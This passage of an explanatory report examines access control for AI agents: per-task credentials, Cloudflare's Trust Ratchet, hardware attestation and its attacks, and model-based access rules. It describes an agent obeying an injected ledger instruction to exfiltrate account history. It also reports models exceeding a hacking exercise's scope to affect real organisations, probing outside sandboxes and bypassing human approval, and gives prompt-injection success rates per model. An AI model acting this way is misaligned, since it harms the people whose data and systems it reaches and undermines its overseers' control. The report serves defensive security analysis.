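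Valente and Zalewski present a vision and no measurements. *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's announcement (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), reports that early internal prototypes and deployments detect more abuse of access, but it gives no figures. InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google has not built all the components. Most companies also keep their data in software they did not write, where they can check individual actions only if the vendor exposes those access decisions to them.

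### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Google wants each access decision to be better informed, while Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, would rather give the agent so little power that there is less to decide. *The Agent Access Model*, which Silverlock published on Cloudflare's blog in August 2026, applies BeyondCorp's distrust of the network to the agent's task. Permission for one action does not carry over to the next. It depends each time on who the agent is, what task it has and which sensitive data it has already touched.

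Each run of an agent gets its own credential, which identifies the agent, the principal it is acting for, and the task, and which expires no later than the task ends. An identity broker binds the credential to a cryptographic key that the harness holds and never passes to the model, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

The standard method for proving possession of such a key covers a request's type and address but not its contents. A poorly written harness could therefore get approval for a message to one recipient and then send it to another. To prevent this, Silverlock requires the harness to finalize the complete request, including the recipient and any other details that affect its scope, before asking for authorization, and then to send exactly that request.

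The most a task can ever do is its capability ceiling. Someone first writes a template for a type of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a run starts, the system computes

ceiling = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority

and then removes anything that the resource's owner or the company's policy forbids. If the template names three tables and the person who starts the task can read only two of them, the agent gets two. It can ask for less during the run but never for more.

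The harness and a network control both enforce the ceiling. The harness checks each tool call and can distinguish reads from updates and inspect the details. But code that the agent starts might open its own connection without going through a tool, so the network control also checks all outbound traffic. It can usually read only the destination, because encryption hides the rest. The two should fail independently, so that a request a faulty harness lets through is still subject to the network's rules. Both rely on a shared record of the task's permissions, and they must refuse the request if that record is unavailable.

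Silverlock calls the last part the Trust Ratchet, which means that the agent's authority can only narrow as the task goes on. The policy lists in advance which data is protected and which abilities the agent loses when it reads that data, such as contacting outside services. When protected data arrives, the harness keeps it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. Even a human administrator cannot loosen them during the task. Work that needs the lost abilities has to start as a new task in a fresh environment. If protected data enters the new task, its restrictions apply there too, unless someone with authority declassifies it.

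People approve templates and a few high-risk actions within the ceiling, and everything else proceeds or fails automatically. This is nearly the opposite of the University of Arizona's rule, which requires approval for each action. Silverlock's reason is approval fatigue, which NERSC also warns about. Windows once showed users so many confirmation prompts that they stopped reading them.

### The finance reconciliation case

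Silverlock illustrates the model with an agent that a finance team runs every night. The agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's messaging channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions.

A scheduler starts the task. The system allows the agent to use only the abilities in the table below, for up to ten minutes, and replaces the service's broad identity with a credential limited to those abilities. The agent has no general tool for sending messages or visiting websites.

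| Ability | When the task starts | After the processor's report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the report from the processor | Allowed | Removed |
| Open a support case with the processor | Allowed | Removed |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Allowed, in a fixed format | Allowed, in a fixed format |

The agent then fetches the report. Policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back while the restrictions take effect. The harness stops any unfinished work that relied on the old permissions, and the network closes connections to the processor. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report to the model, and the agent reads the ledgers.

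In one ledger entry, an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, supposedly for an audit. The agent tries to comply. Its original permissions included the support tool, but it lost that access when the report arrived, so the harness rejects the call. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network blocks that too. The log records both attempts.

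Finally, the agent submits its summary, which can contain only a status and totals. A trusted program validates and stores the summary, then gives the agent an identifier for it. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and always posts to the same channel, so the agent cannot include the account history in a message.

A fixed list of permitted destinations, like the one in NVIDIA's workspace, would not have stopped this theft, because the processor has to be on the list. The ratchet closes the route as soon as the agent has something worth stealing, and nobody has to detect the attacker's text.

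The agent is most likely to find a discrepancy after it has read the report, when this protection no longer lets it open a support case. A person or another system would then have to authorise a new task. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet will block harmless work as well as attacks, and suggests using the record of denials to refine later templates.

The design cannot stop every leak. Silverlock lists leaks through a compromised destination that the policy still allows, an output format loose enough to carry leaked data, and any path that bypasses the two enforcement points. The model's location also matters, because an outside company that runs inference still receives the report and the ledger entries.

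Silverlock considers agents that serve several people an open problem. Suppose Alice can see revenue figures and Bob cannot, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. If the agent summarises a revenue document for Alice and then uses that summary to answer Bob, it leaks the figures, even though Alice's request was legitimate. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a set of simulated office tasks on which agents violated privacy expectations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The post's model avoids the problem by giving each task a single source of authority, so a shared agent has to work separately for each person or use only what everyone is allowed to see.

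### What exists and what is only proposed

Silverlock explains how to build the model's parts but does not measure a working system. Two surveys from November 2026 better show what researchers have built. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) sorts recent systems into four families: those that write policies, those that establish identity and delegate authority, those that check actions, and those that control where information goes.

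Each family has working examples. Progent checks an agent's tool calls and their details against a policy. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers. MiniScope makes requests on the agent's behalf so that the agent never holds a reusable credential. CaMeL separates planning from processing untrusted data, and tracks where each value came from so it can check whether that value is allowed in a particular tool call.

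Zhou and Zhang also record what each mechanism depends on. A program that checks tool calls needs an accurate account of what each tool does. A program that restricts web requests or processes works only if the agent's activity passes through it. A system that tracks information needs correctly labeled data.

A system can fail to enforce a restriction even when each of its components works correctly. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued under it gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the credential is genuine, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

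Checking requests one at a time can also fail when an agent delegates work. If a user authorises the purchase of one item and the agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, both purchases can pass their checks and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them can reserve the only permitted purchase before acting. That record must persist after a timeout, because the first attempt may have gone through without anyone receiving confirmation.

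*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) maps 55 recent systems onto five jobs that Wei and Xiong think agent access control must do: grant authority for a task, choose a plan that fits it, limit what other agents inherit, control the flow of data, and keep track of what has been used or revoked. None of the systems does all five, but Wei and Xiong chose the jobs to suit their own model, so this result partly reflects how they divided the field. Their more informative finding is that many researchers have built ways to generate policies, while very few have built ways to track shared limits and revoked permissions across services.

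They propose a formal model to join the pieces, and its central proof is short. Let *C* be the set of effects that a task allows, and let *κ(c)* be the effects that a tool's signed description lists for a particular call *c*. An enforcement point allows the call only if *κ(c)* ⊆ *C*. If the description is complete, everything an allowed call does is in *κ(c)*, and therefore in *C*. This holds whatever hostile text the agent has read, because the text can change which calls the agent attempts but not what *C* contains.

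The proof holds only if the descriptions are complete and every effect passes through an enforcement point. Wei and Xiong have not tested the model in use, and they acknowledge that a single service without an enforcement point leaves a gap in the model.

Proponents of checking every request cite measurements that suggest many security holes. In a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% offered tools without authentication. The researchers also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested that used OAuth. Huang and colleagues reached a similar figure for insecure authorization by analysing servers' code, so the problem does not seem to be an artefact of one method. Speed seems to be less of an obstacle. The cA2A paper, which describes a way to verify the authority passed from one agent to another, reports about 0.22 milliseconds per step in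 its own test environment. That figure covers only the cryptographic check, not the time needed to run an AI reasoning engine like Google's.

### Control of the runtime

The condition in Wei and Xiong's proof makes an agent's location matter again, although zero trust is supposed to make access decisions independent of it. Silverlock states that the Agent Access Model's guarantee holds only if agents and their traffic cannot bypass the harness and the network control. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to control the harness and the network, or trust whoever does.

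How much location matters depends on what is being checked. Zero trust does make it less important for deciding who can read data in the first place, because a check in front of a resource works wherever the agent is. Google's proxy can refuse a request from any computer in the world, and NIST wants every resource to be reachable only through an enforcement point. The hospital's tool server can likewise limit or refuse a query to the patient table, even though the harness is in a vendor's cloud.

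Once the patient rows are in the vendor's cloud, the hospital cannot close the agent's other connections there or keep the rows from the model. It could ask the vendor to run something like the Trust Ratchet, but it would then depend on the vendor to enforce it. It could instead require the harness to run on a network the hospital controls, but that is a location rule.

The same difficulty arises on machines an organisation owns. At USC CARC, for example, researchers can install their own copy of an agent. A task credential bound to the harness's key would not solve this by itself, because it shows that the software holds the key, and a modified harness on the same machine might hold it too. The organisation would also need attestation, which is meant to prove what software is running.

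Defenders of zero trust can reply that they never meant to discard location. Silverlock describes it as "one signal among many, not a verdict", and older designs also use it as a signal. In BeyondCorp, connecting from a new place can change a user's trust level. Rose and colleagues list network and geographic location among the inputs to an access decision, and give the example of a resource refusing connections from overseas addresses. Valente and Zalewski suggest that a person who appears at the usual hour in the usual place might not need to touch a security key.

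The reply is right about network location, and it also shows that the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. NIST allows two ways of combining signals. In a score-based system, an unusual location lowers a request's score, but other evidence can raise it. In a criteria-based system, a request must meet every condition, and location can be one of them. Location can then be required for access to a resource, as long as it is never enough on its own. NVIDIA's managed workspace meets this condition because an agent must be inside it, and the workspace's second phase still checks the policy on every call.

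But control of the runtime cannot simply be weighed against other signals. A good score on identity and behaviour cannot compensate for a harness that enforces nothing, because the harness supplies much of the evidence about behaviour and carries out the decision. If an agent can send data by an unchecked route, even good checks elsewhere do not protect that data.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this model, which requires companies to route an agent's outbound traffic through a network control. The post recommends using a programmable network and compute platform, which is what Cloudflare sells. The argument for controlling that traffic holds regardless of who makes it, and a company could build the same controls itself. Still, the post presents a vendor's design without independent results. Silverlock advises companies to start with one limited agent, give it a short-lived credential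 for each task, and send its tool calls and outbound connections through enforcement points. A company can do all of this for an agent on its own servers, but if the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor has to do most of it.

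## The case for demanding proof of what is running

An organisation that cannot control a vendor's machine can still ask for evidence of what the machine is running. The hospital would hold back the patient rows, or the key that decrypts them, until it had proof that the machine was running an approved harness in hardware that shuts out even the machine's operator. The same rule would apply whether the harness was in the hospital's own data centre or in the vendor's cloud.

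The technology for this is confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the hypervisor, usually by encrypting its memory. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. Without a TEE, whoever controls the machine can then read the data or alter the program.

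Siddique (2026) concludes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that, for agents, a policy check that runs as ordinary software is only as trustworthy as its operator. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running, would let the hospital check that a vendor had something like Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet switched on.

Attestation proves something much narrower than security, although the Confidential Computing Consortium writes that it "doesn't just claim security, it proves it."

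### Attestation step by step

*RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. Suppose the hospital encrypts its patient rows and will give the key only to an approved harness in the vendor's cloud.

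| Role | Who or what fills it here | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The vendor's machine | Evidence about its own hardware and software |
| Endorser | The chip maker | A signed statement that the chip can produce trustworthy evidence |
| Reference value provider | The harness's developer | The measurements that approved software should produce |
| Verifier | A checking service the hospital trusts | A judgement on the evidence, called an attestation result |
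| Relying party | The hospital's key service | The decision to release the key or refuse |

The machine first measures its software. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each component before starting it, and folds each hash into a running total:

new total = H(old total ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final total, and a program that loads later cannot change it back. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code fixed in the chip measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, so a tampered kernel cannot supply its own measurement.

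The processor then puts the measurement in a report and signs it with an attestation key that only the hardware should hold. A chain of certificates links this key to the chip maker, so the verifier can tell that the report came from a genuine chip.

Next, the verifier compares the measurement with the reference values, which someone must have computed in advance for the approved harness. These values are hashes, so the hospital can't tell from them what the program does. If the developer publishes the source code and a build process that always gives identical output, the hospital can inspect the code and compute the value itself. Otherwise it has to trust the developer's value. Every update changes the measurement, so the hospital must either approve each new version or let the developer do so on its behalf.

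Genuine evidence might still describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. To rule this out, the attester can include the certificate for its encrypted connection in the signed report, which shows that the connection ends inside the TEE. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls a design weak if it adds only a random number from the relying party to the report. The number shows that the report is recent, but not which connection it belongs to.

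If everything matches, the key service releases the key or a short-lived credential. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, treats each release as a renewable lease. The machine's state can change after the first check, so the machine has to keep producing fresh evidence to retain access.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a result that it can show to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might contact an applicant's previous employers. The passport model suits an agent that calls many tool servers, but each server then relies on an earlier check.

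### Workload identity

Many companies already give programs their own identities without special hardware. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE component on each machine checks facts about a running program, such as which user account or container it runs in. If these match an entry an administrator has registered, the SPIRE server issues the program a short-lived identity document. A database can then recognise the hospital's billing program without either storing a password.

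In an ordinary deployment, the operating system supplies those facts, so an administrator who controls the machine can make another program look like the billing program. Hardware attestation gathers evidence beneath the operating system, where that administrator should have no influence.

The two can work together. Sakurai describes a SPIRE plugin that checks hardware evidence from AMD's confidential virtual machines before the SPIRE server issues an identity. Other services then receive an ordinary identity document and don't have to process chip certificates, but they rely on the server to check the evidence properly. Sakurai would prefer each service to verify the hardware evidence itself, which avoids relying on one server but gives every service more work.

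The Confidential Computing Consortium wants agents to have this kind of hardware-backed identity instead of fixed API keys. A stolen API key works from anywhere until someone cancels it, but a credential that depends on fresh attestation should soon stop working once the agent's software no longer matches the policy.

### Current uses

NVIDIA's managed workspace offers optional confidential computing, which protects customers who do not trust their host. It can also help contain an agent that escapes its sandbox and might reach other agents on the same machine. A company that owns its host and gives each agent a separate machine has less reason to add it.

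Microsoft's guidance describes the reverse of the hospital's problem. In edge AI, the model runs on or near the devices that produce the data, often on machines the customer owns. The model's publisher may then want proof from the customer, such as a factory or a shop, before it releases the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

Microsoft proposes that the verifier decide both whether it trusts the machine and software environment and whether it trusts what that environment will load. For the model weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and document indexes, the verifier would need evidence of where each came from and how it was built. Both checks matter because an approved environment can load a poisoned document index, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine. Microsoft also wants evidence about the system that built each component, and about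 whatever built that system, until the chain reaches hardware the verifier accepts.

This standard is hard to meet. A site without a network connection cannot receive live updates or revocations, so it has to do its own checking. Where the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence, Microsoft would postpone risky operations. The protection must also cover the graphics processor or other accelerator, because if it stops at the main processor, a privileged host may be able to read the decrypted weights on their way to the accelerator.

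Large AI vendors already use confidential computing in their own clouds. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of weaknesses in Intel's TDX, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on it for private inference. Apple also publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service. An iPhone sends its request only to servers whose software fingerprint appears in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect the image that matches each fingerprint.

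Siddique describes Confidential MCP (cMCP), one of two related projects that apply attestation to agents' connections. It is an open-source gateway that sits between an agent and its tool servers and runs in a TEE. The gateway checks each tool call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The attestation includes a hash of the policy, so an auditor can confirm that the rules in force were the ones the company approved. The gateway also produces a signed record of the calls and decisions, which an outsider can verify without trusting the operator.

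The verifier's developers have tested it on real evidence from an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine in Google's. The software is still a developer preview, and its evidence covers nothing beyond the gateway. The record shows that the hospital's agent asked a tool server for 40 rows and that the policy allowed it, but not whether the tool server ran the query as requested.

Siddique also co-authored the cA2A proposal, which builds on A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another. In A2A, a signed card establishes who an agent claims to be. Wei and Xiong note that the card does not limit the authority that agent receives from another. They say cA2A is meant to close this gap with credentials whose scope can only narrow and a record of origin at each step.

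*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes a system called Omega that treats the agent, its base model, any add-ons to the model, and its tools as untrusted until it has measured them. Omega turns the whole configuration into an identity that the agent includes in its messages, so another agent can check what it is dealing with before they share work.

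### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows which code started, on what kind of chip, and with what firmware beneath it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the reference values are, and how much one trusts the chip maker's attestation service.

The evidence does not show which country the machine is in or who operates it. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an Intel draft, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge that a customer cannot tell from attestation alone whether a machine belongs to the cloud company that claims to host the customer's work. A hospital that must keep records in one country could receive perfect evidence from a machine in another.

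Attestation also does not show that the approved code is good. If the approved harness lets the model email anyone, attestation confirms only that this flawed harness is running. Siddique makes the same point about cMCP, whose evidence shows which policy applied but not whether it was the right one.

Attestation does not detect hostile text. When the model reads a malicious instruction in a patient's notes, the harness's measurement stays the same, because the notes are data and the code has not changed. Microsoft would therefore put a program with fixed rules between the model and its tools to limit which actions the model can take, with what details and how often. That program would hold the credentials and would itself need attestation.

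Zero trust checks each request, which limits what a misled model can do, and attestation gives a distant customer grounds to believe that those checks are running. An attested harness without such checks would keep the vendor's staff away from the hospital's data, but an attacker's text could still steer the model into sending the data out.

If the harness calls a model on someone else's servers, attestation of the harness also does not show which model answered. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying agents, distinguishes a TEE's proof that certain code is running from SVIP, a separate technique that aims to show that a specific model produced a specific output. A customer who wants both assurances has to ask for them separately.

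### Attacks on the chips

All of this relies on the attestation key staying inside the chip. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers. They used a device that observes traffic between the processor and its memory, and built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at about $170,000, which helped defenders of TEEs argue that only a well-funded laboratory could mount such an attack.

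With a stolen key, the researchers could sign false evidence for software running unprotected on any computer. They passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation while running a chat interface for a language model outside a TEE, and presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They also extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

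The weakness comes from the encryption method Intel adopted so that its server chips could protect up to a terabyte of memory. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers encrypted memory in a way that resisted this kind of observation, but they could protect only 512 MB. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Two other attacks disclosed in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access, but SecurityWeek reports that they worked only on an older type of memory.

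The makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated scope, however. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and AMD released fixes for it starting in December 2025.

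This reply accurately describes what the makers designed. Server TEEs are meant for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the machines. But Chuang and colleagues found that many projects used TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admitted any machine with valid attestation, wherever it was and whoever owned it. Those networks relied on the chips for a protection that the makers had excluded.

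Newer research weakens the makers' position further by showing that an attacker does not always need physical access to the machine. Fabricked, an attack that uses only software, lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it worked every time in the researchers' tests. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor. *TDXRay* describes attacks on Intel's TDX that also run in software on the host.

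TEE makers do claim to protect against a malicious host, so these results count against TEEs by the makers' own standard. Companies can often fix software flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can then refuse machines that lack it. This works less well once an attacker has a chip's root secret, because the attacker may be able to forge the evidence the verifier uses to check the firmware version.

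### Who holds the machine

If physical possession of a machine can defeat its attestation, a relying party has to care who possesses it. The risk also extends to other machines, because a verifier that accepts evidence from any genuine chip of a certain type can be fooled by a key extracted from any one of them, including one an attacker bought second-hand and opened at home.

Birkholz and colleagues observed in 2023 that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so an organisation might trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical device that someone else owns. The organisation could act as an endorser and vouch only for its own machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, since the disclosure of the TEE.fail attack, several projects have begun checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places.

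Intel's draft proposes a standard form for such checks, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which is a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. A verifier checks that the processor identifier in the endorsement matches the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, proposes a similar certificate that covers chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails the check because the chip maker's certificate ties it to a different processor. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

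Either certificate shows only that an organisation has vouched for a chip, and the verifier has to infer that the chip is still behind the organisation's locked doors. If the organisation sells the machine, or a technician carries it out, the certificate remains valid until it expires or the organisation revokes it. Intel's tool issues endorsements that last five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods. Sakurai does not cover attackers who can get at the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation responsible for keeping them out. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, accepts stronger evidence, such as members witnessing a machine in person, but gathering it costs much more than issuing a certificate.

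For the hospital, the value of attestation depends on who owns the servers the vendor uses. If the vendor rents them from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff cannot physically open the machines. Attestation then protects the patient rows from the vendor fairly well, provided the hospital trusts the cloud company and the chip maker. If the vendor owns the servers, attestation still helps against remote intruders and ordinary administrators who lack a working exploit, but it gives weaker protection against the vendor, which can physically open the machines.

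The hospital could instead run the attested harness in its own data centre. It would then control physical access to the machine, and the measurements could still reveal an altered harness. But this arrangement would also satisfy a rule that the harness must run inside the hospital.

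## The case for deciding access by model

A harness inside the hospital's own network still calls a model, and models differ widely in how easily hostile text misleads them. An organisation could therefore base an agent's access partly on which model drives it. The hospital might let an agent with a resistant model read patients' notes and send email in the same task, but let an agent with a less resistant model do only one or the other. This rule is meant to make it less likely that the model is misled, while location rules and request checks limit the damage if it is.

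### How far models differ

*FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, compares how often prompt injection, an attack through hostile text, succeeds against 22 models. The company took office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had seen in the real world. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

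| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

The margins of error range from about 2 to 7 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are therefore too close to rank, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

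Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar spread on a benchmark from Gray Swan, another AI security company. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It draws on public competitions in which people attacked leading models, and contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest.

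Anthropic is reporting on its own product here, and the conditions were not quite equal. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard misuse filters but without its special defences against injection, while Gray Swan reached other companies' models through their public services, which may add safeguards. PromptArmor tested newer models and put two of Google's ahead of Anthropic's best. Developers' own figures are even harder to compare because the companies test different products and report different measures, as VentureBeat points out. An organisation that wanted to rank models for an access rule would need a single outside test that ran them all under the same conditions.

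Even so, the argument for considering the model is strong. The expected harm from injection is roughly

hostile texts the agent reads × chance that each one works × harm within the agent's reach

Location rules and request checks mostly reduce the last term. In PromptArmor's test, replacing Grok 4.5 with Gemini 4 Carbon cut the middle term by a factor of 38. A hospital that has already restricted its agents as far as their work allows would still gain from changing models.

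Models also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for the test. This result covers one model. It also supports network controls at least as much as deciding access by model, since the institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

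According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 tries to reach resources outside its sandbox significantly less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and about as often as Claude Opus 5. It also ignores explicit constraints less than earlier models. But it is slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and it more readily accepts claims of authorization that it cannot check. Whether Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5 should get wider access depends on which of these risks worries the organisation more.

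### Rules that name a model

The simplest rule based on the model is a ban. Fred Hutch's cluster rules mostly concern outbound connections, but they also prohibit "any use of DeepSeek", including its models, websites and any tool built on them. The centre cites surveillance and security concerns, and similar bans by governments and other institutions. Researchers may run other companies' models offline on the same cluster, so this ban depends on the model rather than on where it runs.

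Surveillance is a weak reason to ban an offline copy of a DeepSeek model, because a model on a machine with no outbound access can't send anything to its developer, though it is a good reason to keep prompts away from the service that the Chinese company itself operates. A ban on the offline copy would have to be justified by the model's behaviour or by the convenience of a rule that nobody has to interpret. PromptArmor's results give the behavioural argument some support, since injection attacks on both DeepSeek models succeeded about half the time. But the attacks succeeded more often against Beam 1.0 and Grok 4.5, both from American companies, so a ban based on injection risk would have to start with those models.

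An organisation could instead list approved models, or set a maximum attack success rate for each kind of data. Either rule would have to name exact versions, because the rate can change a lot between them. It fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, but rose from 31.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule that approved "Kimi" based on K3's result would also have admitted the more vulnerable K3.1 Pro.

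### Rankings that change with the test

Testing a model against a fixed set of known attacks can make it look safer than it is, because attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason at length before answering. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

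| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 is the safest of the four models without the probes, but Fable 5.1 is safer than Sonnet 5 with them. These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect, because Shade practised on the same scenarios Gray Swan used to score it, and few attackers get 200 tries unnoticed. The reversals still matter because an access rule based on the model needs a safety ranking that stays the same when the attacker or the safeguards change.

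The last column also shows that results depend heavily on the software around the model. The probes cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than three quarters without changing the model. VentureBeat reports that Meta's separate guardrail programs reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. With extended reasoning switched off, Sonnet 5's rate against the stronger attacker doubles to 40.30%. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 44.83 percentage points in the attack success rate, more than half of that range. Cisco notes that users of a product built on the model may be unable to see this setting. Changing the prompt can also help.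 Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its consumer app improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

A model can resist prompt injection well but be poor at refusing malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from its user less often than any other model in the comparison. That would make it a reasonable choice for reading outside email on behalf of trusted staff, and a worse one for a service open to the public.

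### One name, several models

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under two names, with different safeguards. Two models can also answer under one name. When Anthropic launched the first of this line in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics in Fable 5's place. The company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

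Substitution happened far more often in the Shade coding tests. Of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95% in the run with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the run with the stronger one. In the second run, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8 and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the substitution made no measurable difference. A hospital that approved Fable 5.1 for its coding agents would in practice also have approved Opus 4.8, which might have answered most of the requests during an attack.

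*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report, describes professional testers who could not readily tell which model was answering under the Fable 5 name. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had also planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers about AI development without telling users, and dropped the plan within 48 hours after an outcry. Users can now see when the older model takes over, but a tool server the agent connects to still receives no notice of the switch.

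Many harnesses combine models; one might use an expensive model to plan a task and a cheap one to summarise the documents it finds. If the cheap model reads a document containing a malicious instruction and copies that instruction into its summary, the attack reaches the planner through a model that the access rule may not cover.

### What the receiving service sees

If the hospital settles on a list of approved models anyway, its tool server has to find out which model produced each request. A request made under the Model Context Protocol includes almost no information about this. It can carry a field called clientInfo, which holds the client's name and version, such as "my-app" and "1.0" in an example from Model Context Protocol (2026). The client's developer chooses both, and they identify an application. A coding tool that lets its user switch models can send the same name and version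 before and after the switch.

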